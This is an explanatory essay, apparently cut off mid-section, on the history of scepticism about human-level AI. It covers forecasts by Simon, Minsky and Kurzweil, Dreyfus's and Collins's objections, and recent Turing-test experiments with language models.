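# Why cognitive scientists and social theorists doubted that human-level AI was near

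## What was forecast and who objected

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks about as well as a person. AI researchers have forecast its arrival since the field began in the 1950s. Since the 1960s, some philosophers, psychologists, linguists and sociologists have argued that it was not close. Most of these sceptics studied people rather than computers, and they usually argued that the forecasters had misjudged what human thinking consists of. They pointed to bodily skill, growing up in a society, culture built up over generations, and mental machinery that computers lack.

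Most AI laboratories call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, requires the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's profile *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave an even stricter definition in an interview quoted by ZME Science: AI that can do everything any human can do, only better. A machine that did most paid work well but could not learn a new trade on the job might meet OpenAI's definition but not the other two.

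All three definitions concern performance, meaning what the machine gets done, regardless of how. People who argue about human-level AI often mean something else. Some mean a machine that reaches its answers by the same kind of thinking as people. Others mean a full participant in human society, one that people trust, hold to account and accept as a judge of good and bad work.

A machine that diagnoses illness performs like a doctor if its diagnoses are as good as a doctor's. It could do this without thinking like a doctor, by weighing symptoms in a way no human would. Even if it did think like one, it would not yet belong to the profession, since it has never answered to a patient's family or argued with colleagues over what counts as proper care. Nearly all the forecasts are about performance. Many of the objections start from thinking or membership, and they apply to performance only on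 the further assumption that a machine could not do what people do unless it thought or lived as they do. Much of the dispute is about whether that assumption is true.

### The forecasts

The most quoted forecast comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Many retellings, including RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), date the remark to 1965. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, found it in a text from 1960. He also found that Simon went on to predict that people would keep jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI at all.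 But Simon's reason was economic. He expected people to keep the jobs where the machines' advantage was smallest, so his claim about what machines *could* do is still roughly as bold as it sounds.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed to him a forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, whose reporter got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

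Simon and Minsky did not speak for everyone in their field. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would do anything a human can do and would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He explained his reasoning in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially since 1939, through several changes of hardware. Kurzweil estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and he took the date from that trend.

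The date depends heavily on that estimate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, gives his estimate for all living human brains combined as around 10²⁶ computations per second. That comes to more than 10¹⁶ for each brain, over ten thousand times the figure he gave on the radio. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a gap of that size takes some thirteen or fourteen years to close. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and thought that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too.

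The laboratories now give their own dates, and those dates have been moving closer. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and was saying two to three years by October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. OpenAI has a narrower target, an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and reports strong progress toward it in *Research acceleration* (2026).

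### How the machines work

Simon and Minsky made their forecasts about one kind of machine, and Hassabis is talking about another.

In symbolic AI, the early approach, programmers wrote knowledge and reasoning into the machine as explicit symbols and rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". The program drew conclusions by applying these rules. Muehlhauser cites a useful example, R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. But someone had to foresee every situation and write a rule for it.

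A neural network learns a task through training, without anyone writing rules for it. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the network produces an output, and a program measures how far that output is from the right one, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the network can do the task, though its designers usually cannot say where it stores any particular piece of knowledge.

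A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. As it improves, it picks up grammar, facts, styles and some of the patterns of argument in what people have written. At this stage the model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so its developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

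They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a program adjusts the model to make attempts that score well more likely. The score can depend on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a piece of software passes its tests. The model is then no longer only imitating text, and it can find a method that no one showed it, as long as something can score the outcome.

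An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command based on that result. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to the whole sequence and score only whether the job got done.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that drops an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, showed how much the surrounding software matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which deletes the model's reasoning after every move. Business Standard reports that the same model scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, does not regard the result as proof of AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

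An objection to one of these designs may not apply to the others. The objection that no one could ever write down all the rules of ordinary life is a serious problem for symbolic AI, but much less of one for a network that has no written rules. The objection that a machine merely recombines what people have already said applies more to next-word prediction than to reinforcement learning.

### Four strengths of objection

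The boldest objection is that no computer could ever reach human-level intelligence. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued this in 1961, partly from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas published a better-known version the same year, arguing that the human mind is not a rule-following machine because a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people can't be sure that their own reasoning is. Muehlhauser gives Taube a simpler reply, asking why a machine can't be intelligent without violating the theorem if a human brain can.

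Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes the more limited claim that the present method will not lead to human-level AI. In a 2021 book, reviewed in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, Larson argued that symbolic AI relies on deduction and neural networks on induction, or finding regularities in data. He argued that human thought also needs *abduction*, forming a new hypothesis to explain a puzzling fact, and that nobody knows how to program it. Larson considers it an open scientific question whether anyone ever will. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became the best-known critic of early AI, had earlier made a similar objection to hand-written rules.

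In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described machines smarter than people as a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it", but gave no date. Other sceptics have given dates. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) set out the terms of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that no computer would pass the test by 2029.

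The last objection is that AGI is too ill-defined for anyone to forecast it or announce its arrival. Critics raised it in 2026 when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and also welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, replied that nobody had ever been able to agree on a definition and that the term had become marketing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, makes a milder objection. He complained about people "declaring victory without a definition", but he has his own ten-point definition and holds that Astra meets one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. If Marcus is right, AGI can be defined well enough to show that no one has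 reached it.

Refuting one of these claims doesn't refute the others, as machine translation shows. Taube held that translating between languages takes intuition, which computers cannot have. Shannon thought that first-rate translation would need some grasp of meaning, and that getting there might take time and significant innovation. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. Neural networks now do it routinely, which counts heavily against Taube. It doesn't count against Shannon's view, because the success took decades and came from a different kind of system. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that such work might need a machine in which no single component has an easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. Similarly, when Simon's twenty years ran out, that was evidence against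 his date but did not support Taube's "never".

### Understanding and performance

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Readers often mistake this famous argument for a fifth objection, or for a version of "no computer ever could". Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other shapes, which are excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker. Yet the man understands none of it, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program.

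The most common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

Searle's Chinese room argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He aimed the argument at "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, rather than "weak AI", the claim that it could act intelligently. A machine that did every intellectual task as well as a person but understood nothing would be consistent with Searle's conclusion, and it would still be human-level AI in the sense the forecasters mean. A sceptic can add that a machine without understanding will fail at some tasks, but that is a separate claim and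 needs evidence about where machines fail.

As of December 2026, AI systems write software, prove mathematical conjectures, use ordinary computer programs and find previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI reports that its agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that those agents completed successfully.

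## The argument from bodily skill and unwritten background knowledge

Hubert Dreyfus built his case against early AI on the observation that skilled people usually can't state the rules they work by. RAND, a research organisation, had recruited him to evaluate Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's AI programme (Brey 2001), and Simon called the resulting evaluation garbage. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who kept trying for centuries to turn lead into gold because they had early success in getting quicksilver out of what looked like dirt.

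Much of Dreyfus's evidence came from chess. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The programs of the time chose a move by counting out the possible replies, then the replies to those, and so on. The number of positions grows exponentially, so programmers added heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which branches to ignore. Dreyfus compared this with a transcript of a human player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then started counting out moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, which leaves little room for checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought that the rest of the board, at the edge of the player's attention, made the area around the rook look promising, a process he called "zeroing in". He asked why a player who had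 been counting out moves unconsciously and fast would switch at that point to doing it consciously and slowly.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) adopted his brother's later account of how people reach this stage. A beginner at chess follows rules about features anyone can pick out, such as the value of the pieces. With experience, the player starts to see things that depend on context, such as a weak king's side, and then learns to pick out what matters for a goal. A grandmaster sees almost at once what to do. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the grandmaster still followed the beginner's rules unconsciously, just as we don't suppose that cyclists ride with invisible training wheels.

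On this account, experts rely on a sense of what matters in the situation in front of them, not on rules. A machine that runs on explicit rules has no such sense, so its programmers must supply the equivalent as further facts and rules. They can do this in a closed domain, where they can list in advance everything that might matter, but not in ordinary life, where the list has no end. Dreyfus therefore expected rule-based programs to do well on simple versions of a task and then stall, and he thought this was already happening in chess, translation and pattern recognition.

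The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines, because even if people don't follow rules, some set of rules might still produce the same behaviour. Dreyfus granted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry. He objected that nobody knew the equations, and that solving even the simplest would take far too long. His claim was therefore about which programs people could feasibly write.

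### The four assumptions

In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus attacked the assumption that all thinking breaks down into discrete, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided it into four separate assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain works through something like on/off switches. Dreyfus thought the evidence from neurophysiology was against it, since the rate at which a neuron fires seemed to carry information. He added that even a digital brain would not show that Newell and Simon were right, because it might be a mass of randomly connected neurons with no program.

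The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules. Hubert Dreyfus accused researchers of confusing a description of behavior with the process that produces it. Physicists can describe the planets' orbits with differential equations, for example, without supposing that the planets move by solving them.

A researcher can give up both of these and still hold the epistemological assumption, that whatever people know can be put into formal terms, whether or not people use those terms themselves. The ontological assumption, which concerns the world rather than the mind, is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of logically independent facts that stay the same from one situation to the next. If there are no such facts, programmers have nothing to load into the machine.

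### Why rules call for more rules

In one simple story, a girl gets an invitation to a friend's birthday party. She shakes her money box, and it makes no sound. Most young children understand that she wants to buy a present and has no money.

To reach the child's conclusion, a program needs rules: guests bring presents, presents cost money, money boxes hold coins, and coins rattle. But banknotes don't rattle, and neither do coins in a tightly packed box. The child never considers banknotes, but the programmer has to add these exceptions to the program. The program then needs a rule about when to consider them, and that rule will have exceptions too.

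Marvin Minsky's remedy was to store descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. A frame for a birthday party, for example, would list the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replied that the program must first recognise that it is dealing with a birthday party, and that it would need another frame to do that, and so on without end.

The *frame problem*, in the form Dreyfus gives, is how a program with a large set of facts about the world can work out which ones still hold after something happens. When the girl hands over a present, its owner changes but its colour doesn't. Whether her friend is pleased may depend on what the other guests brought. Logicians have found workable ways to write "everything else stays as it was" into a formal system, so the narrow version of the problem is less serious than it once looked. Dreyfus had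 in mind the broader difficulty of finding the relevant facts without going through all the irrelevant ones.

Dreyfus thought a program could fail for this reason even in chess, where the rules are complete. Suppose a programmer has to define "danger". A piece is in danger if an enemy piece attacks it, unless a less valuable piece defends it or capturing it would allow a forced mate. It also matters who is ahead and who has the initiative. As the programmer refines the definition, it covers more of the board, until some of its terms can't be defined without first knowing which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that the program would either play crudely or get stuck in a loop. A human player avoids this by making "danger" only as precise as the current decision requires.

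Programmers can do something similar by stopping the regress at a point that is good enough for the job. The program R1 configured computer orders profitably on that basis. But such a program fails in situations its programmers hadn't allowed for, which come up constantly in everyday life. Minsky had been very confident in 1967, but by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

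### Plans and the photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, came to a related conclusion by watching people struggle with a photocopier. She published the study in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The copier had an experimental computerised help system. Its designers assumed that users have a plan, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document, and that the machine could guide them by working out which step they had reached.

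Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs, so that they would explain to each other what they thought was going on. She then laid out each session in columns that separated what the users said and did from the few actions the machine could detect, such as a button press. Other columns set the machine's response beside the designers' reason for it.

The machine couldn't detect most of what users did to make sense of the instructions. When they made a mistake that looked like a correct step, it continued to the next instruction, and they got further off track. When an instruction appeared a second time, they couldn't tell whether to repeat the step for the next page or whether they had done it wrong. A person standing beside them would have quickly cleared this up.

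Suchman concluded that people use plans to orient themselves before acting and to explain themselves afterwards, but that plans don't determine what they do. A canoeist may study rapids from above and choose a route, but once in the water has to rely on skill. Her study is evidence against building machines that treat behaviour as carrying out a plan. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, because much of the trouble came from how little the one she studied could detect. A present-day model with a camera and a microphone would have most of the evidence that Suchman had.

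### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, answered the 1965 paper at length and with open contempt. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he attacked the paper's reasoning without addressing whether its conclusions were true.

In one passage that Papert criticized, Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would have to leave out some possibly relevant facts, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner or a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that the same was true of any other bettor. He called holding machines to a standard that no person meets the "superhuman human fallacy." He also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution, and that he trusted introspection too far, since the blue sky looks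 continuous to us even though the retina is a mosaic of separate cells.

Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do. That objection has held up very well. But Papert did not know how to give computers common sense either, and bigger computers did not make hand-written rules work.

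He also arranged the most famous incident in the dispute, a 1967 chess game at MIT in which Dreyfus lost badly to a program by Richard Greenblatt. A computing newsletter printed the game alongside Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction.

He was right about that sentence, and he never wrote that computers would always lose to people at chess. He said the obstacle in a finite game like chess was only practical, since a machine could in principle calculate every possibility. But this does not fully excuse him, because in the same paper he put chess among the activities that programmers could handle only to a small extent, and he wrote in the summary that significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Greenblatt's program appeared within two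 years and ran on an ordinary digital computer.

Judging by the later history of chess, Dreyfus seems to have been right that good players zero in on promising moves, but wrong that a digital computer couldn't. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. This was what Dreyfus called counting out, and it worked far better than he had thought likely. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network that had learned, by playing against itself, which moves to examine, beat the leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

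### Networks that learn

Neural networks at first suited Dreyfus's argument. In an essay on AI's two rival schools, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted researchers who took problem solving as their model of intelligence with those who took learning. Networks gave Dreyfus an answer to defenders of symbolic AI, who had asked for years what could produce intelligent behaviour if not symbols and rules. His example was NETtalk, which learned to read English text aloud from a few pages with the pronunciations supplied. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and found no consistent set of higher-level features across the runs. He took this as evidence that a skill doesn't require a theory of its domain.

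Dreyfus still expected networks to fail, because he thought they would not generalise as people do. He wrote in 1992 that the revived approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He described an army network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them. Someone then noticed that the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source and the story may be a legend, but his point holds even if it is. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a learner without human common sense may settle on one that no person would.

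He also considered reinforcement learning, which he called "a small step in the right direction". A backgammon program had already used it to reach the level of a good tournament player. But which features matter depends on the situation and on the other features present, so a machine gathering statistics on relevance would face an exponential explosion. He thought the brain might manage this with its hundreds of thousands of billions of adjustable connections, a scale he considered far beyond any foreseeable computer.

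This was the relevance problem again, and Dreyfus was largely wrong about it. For each word it processes, a large language model computes from the surrounding text how much weight to give the other words, rather than keeping separate statistics for every situation. Training adjusts how it computes these weights. Such models follow the story of the money box easily, though nobody wrote them a rule about coins. But they still sometimes rely on the wrong pattern, as the tank network supposedly did.

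Their success is also awkward for Dreyfus's criticism of the epistemological assumption, which he defined as the claim that whatever can be understood can be expressed in the kind of logical relations that digital circuits compute. A trained network running on a digital computer is an enormous system of such relations, though people couldn't write it themselves or read it after it was trained.

By 2007 Dreyfus thought he had won the argument over symbolic AI, and he was criticising researchers who claimed to have taken his advice. Rodney Brooks of MIT had built insect-like robots that relied on their sensors instead of an internal map. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but noted that the robots reacted only to fixed features of their surroundings. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written a program that played a video game by responding to what objects were for, such as a block of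 ice to kick. In both cases, he said, the designers had decided in advance what could be relevant, and neither system could learn that something new was relevant. He saw more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how activity across the whole brain changes over time.

### Having a body and caring about the outcome

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland restated Dreyfus's case in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), this time against neural networks. He answered the objection that machine learning had made Dreyfus obsolete by arguing that its successes were all in narrow tasks. General intelligence, he argued, requires an understanding of cause and effect, which people acquire by intervening in the world and seeing what happens. Computers are not in the world, since they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act, and he concluded that AGI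 is impossible in principle.

The argument about acting looks weaker now than in 2020, because an agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else is intervening and observing the result, though only inside a computer. The best current systems are also no longer "narrow."

Robots have also made progress. In 1967 Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, but Papert thought this was a question for engineers. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm trained largely in simulation had won 13 of its 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and none of the advanced players. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they didn't always succeed. These results are one and two years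 old, so robots can now do at least this much. They show that machines can also learn bodily skills without written rules.

They also came in the wrong order for Dreyfus's theory. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that intelligence rests on a more basic way of coping with the world that we share with animals. If a machine had to master that first, robots should have learned to clear a table before any program could do advanced mathematics. A sceptic can reply that language models depend on text written by people with bodies. That seems true, but a sceptic who says this concedes that the machine itself may not need a body. The sociologist Harry Collins, a sceptic on other grounds, also thinks that very little body is necessary. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, sides with Dreyfus and considers it a fallacy to think that intelligence can exist without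 a body.

How much the body matters also depends on the definition of human-level AI. If it means matching people at intellectual tasks, a machine doesn't need to be able to fix a sink. Robots' clumsiness is a bigger problem under OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work.

The frame problem, understood as the argument that a system would need endless rules, applies only to symbolic AI. The argument about caring does not depend on rules in the same way. Dreyfus pointed out in 1992 that reinforcement learning needs someone to specify what counts as success. That is easy in backgammon, but most of life has no formula for success, and people manage without one because they can judge how things are going by their needs and emotions.

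Developers have since partly got round this by training models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Nobody has to write the formula, but the model then relies on the judges' standard, which may fail in situations they never saw. Dreyfus gave the example of the 1973 oil crisis, when a network trained on the old economy would have needed retraining and even its trainers might not have known the right answers. He thought networks couldn't detect on their own when what they had learned no longer applied.

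That is a claim about performance, so evidence can settle it. OpenAI's research agents still need help from people, which is consistent with the claim but would be equally consistent with the agents being merely unfinished. The share of work they complete alone has been rising. Dreyfus himself traced human needs to a biological body "socialized into a culture", and better robots would supply at most the body, without the socialization.

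## The argument that intelligence belongs to societies

The sociologist Harry Collins agrees with Dreyfus that experts know more than they can put into words, but he thinks they get this knowledge from other people. For 45 years he studied the physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He concluded that they, like people in general, learn through *socialisation*. This means acquiring a group's language, skills and standards by living among its members. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins (2018) based an argument about computers on this conclusion.

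The book, as quoted by Conversational Leadership, argues that no computer will have full human-like intelligence, including fluent language and the ability to pass a severe Turing test, unless it is fully embedded in human society. It also argues that incremental progress on current techniques won't embed a computer in society, and so won't lead to that kind of intelligence.

The technique Collins had in mind was deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large collections of examples. He did not rule out that a machine could someday succeed. In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, he said this would require a breakthrough, which would come from trying to build social machines instead of brains.

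Collins also sets a more demanding standard than the forecasters do. In *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net*, Collins (2017) asked whether a program could act as a "social prosthesis", a replacement for a human being in society. A machine might do most paid work well without anyone mistaking it for a colleague. His argument therefore counts against the forecasts only to the extent that the work requires a group member's understanding of how the group thinks.

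### Learning from the people around you

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that the brain mostly extracts knowledge from the groups it finds itself in. He says a person's fluency in a language depends on the society around them, as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid it is dipped into. He made the same point to BCS using Ray Kurzweil's picture of the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, to which Collins would add a top layer made up of the pattern recognisers in everyone else's brains. Someone who grows up where nobody plays cricket can't recognise a cricket bat, however well their own brain works.

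Collins accepts that the brain matters but claims that having the right kind is not enough. Cats and dogs grow up in human families and never learn to talk because, he says, they have the wrong kind of brain and speech anatomy.

Much of what a group passes on is *tacit knowledge*, which people have but haven't put into words. Collins uses it to define a group. People with brown hair aren't a group in his sense, because an outsider could pass as one of them just by lying. Chemists are, because an outsider would find it much harder to pass as one when questioned by a chemist.

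Some actions need this knowledge more than others. A soldier's salute is the same movement every time, so a machine that copies the movement has copied the action. A greeting has to change with the company and the occasion, and the same words and gestures in the wrong place may come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) call actions like the salute *mimeomorphic* and actions like the greeting *polimorphic*. Machines can take over mimeomorphic actions, but performing polimorphic ones requires knowing what the situation calls for, which Collins thinks comes from socialisation.

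Collins disagrees with Dreyfus about how much of a body intelligence requires. He argues that if it required much of one, people with severe physical disabilities would not be fluent speakers, yet they become fluent by talking with others. He calls the result *interactional expertise*, a command of a group's language that someone can acquire without practising the group's skills.

Collins's best evidence is his own career. He never worked as a physicist, but he talked with gravitational-wave physicists for decades. He then took part in imitation games, in which a member of a group questions a real member and an outsider posing as one, and tries to tell them apart. He passed as a gravitational-wave physicist twice. He says he would have no hope of passing as an AI researcher, because he has spent much less time with them.

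Collins's success is good evidence that talk can stand in for practice, but it also creates a problem for his argument. If language is enough without the practical skill, a bodiless machine is excluded only if it must learn the language in conversation. Collins's success doesn't show that it must, because he learned the language in conversation himself and nobody had tried reading everything instead.

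The linguist Daniel Everett reached a similar view from the study of language and culture. Everett (2015) argued in *A Cultural Context* that people learn to reason within a system of ranked values, organised knowledge and social roles, helped by their emotions and social ties. "There is no computer with cousins and opinions about them," he wrote. But he also likened an AI to an airliner and a person to an eagle. Both fly, so the comparison suggests that a machine may reach the same result by other means, and the forecasts require no more than that. Everett's more specific claim, that no computer could learn a human language, has held up poorly.

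### Short leg and the severe Turing test

In 2018, Collins tested Google Translate by having it translate English phrases into another language and back. One phrase was "I field at short leg", which in cricket means fielding at a position close to the batter. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which are spoken in places where people play cricket. Baum (2020) reports in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Collins's book, that the phrase came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". The program did well only with languages whose speakers had written a lot about cricket.

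Collins also used a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because it was too big. If "big" becomes "small", "it" must refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. In French the pronoun must change too, because the word for trophy is masculine and the one for suitcase is feminine. Google's translation used the masculine both times. Collins called such trials "disenchantment devices" and encouraged readers to try them at home.

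Collins thought a Turing test should probe for weaknesses like these. Programs had already passed easy versions. A severe version would have highly skilled judges who could ask about anything and go on for a long time. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, but Collins told BCS that he could see no way for one to pass a good enough test by then.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, accepted much of this. He found the case for a harder Turing test persuasive and thought Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master language. Baum wrote that a translation program had only patterns in language data and no conception of grammar, let alone cricket. He complained that the book contained little about AI techniques, especially the alternatives to deep learning.

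Baum mainly doubted the remedy. In a 2011 survey he had helped run, most AGI researchers thought an advanced system could work with text or voice alone, without a robotic or virtual body. He suspected that such limited interaction would be enough, though he thought the question was hard to settle at the time.

Language models have since settled part of the question. They learned to use language fluently through deep learning, mostly from text, and they now handle sentences like the ones about the trophy and short leg without trouble. Baum was right that this didn't require rich interaction, but he and Collins were both wrong about what deep learning could do with language.

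### Turing tests since 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each participant hold two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. They ran the experiment on two separate populations and registered their plans in advance. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, about as often as the real person. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, at 21%.

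The two successful models were instructed to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. The same article reports nearly 500 participants in total and a separate replication with 15-minute conversations.

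This test does not meet Collins's standard, because the conversations were short and the judges were students and online volunteers with no special skill at judging. The students did slightly better than the volunteers, possibly because they could ask about life on their own campus. Collins would expect that, since such questions draw on knowledge that a group shares and outsiders lack.

A Finnish experiment using the imitation-game method that Collins helped develop came closer. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish makes up a small share of models' training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

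Each of 36 judges questioned a person and the model in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona instructions, which partly answers Bergen's doubt. Its instructions were to act as a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. The researchers added only that its answers should match the length of the human's.

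At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers subtracted the wrong answers from the right ones and divided by the total, which gave a score of 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model passed by the criterion they had registered beforehand.

Language had been the best clue in earlier games between people, because outsiders get the local way of speaking slightly wrong, but it was the worst clue here. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and were right in 2 and wrong in 15. They did slightly better when they judged by the memories, feelings or tastes expressed in an answer.

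The test was still less severe than its length suggests. The median judge asked five questions, and all the judges were answering someone else's questions at the same time. With only 36 games, the true score could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.36, so the results don't rule out moderately successful judging. The judges were also ordinary Finns who asked the model about everyday life.

Specialists seem to be harder to fool. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a Turing test among rock climbers. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary, the model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This may seem to support Dreyfus, since the model has no body with which to feel fear. Collins could answer that someone who had spent years in climbers' company without ever climbing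 would know how they talk about fear.

Machines also have a harder time passing as human in speech than in typed text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, human judges classified dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. Some of that accuracy may reflect how the voices sounded rather than the words spoken.

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes how some people take results like these as a sign of intelligence, some say that passing does not show intelligence, and others deny that any model has really passed. By Collins's standard no model has, so his prediction has not yet failed. His premise about embedding lists fluency, a severe Turing test and full human-like intelligence together, so a machine that is only fluent does not strictly refute it. But he had treated fluency as the mark of a socialised person, and the models became fluent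 without a family, a school or a conversation partner. That counts heavily against his reasons for the premise, even if the models fail a harder test.

### Socialised by the internet

Collins changed his argument after language models arrived. He now says they succeeded because they come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. Symbolic programs contained rules extracted from experts, and those rules soon went out of date. A network that learns from text finds patterns a culture has put there, and can in principle keep up as the culture changes. The models are therefore partly embedded in society, but only through what people have written.

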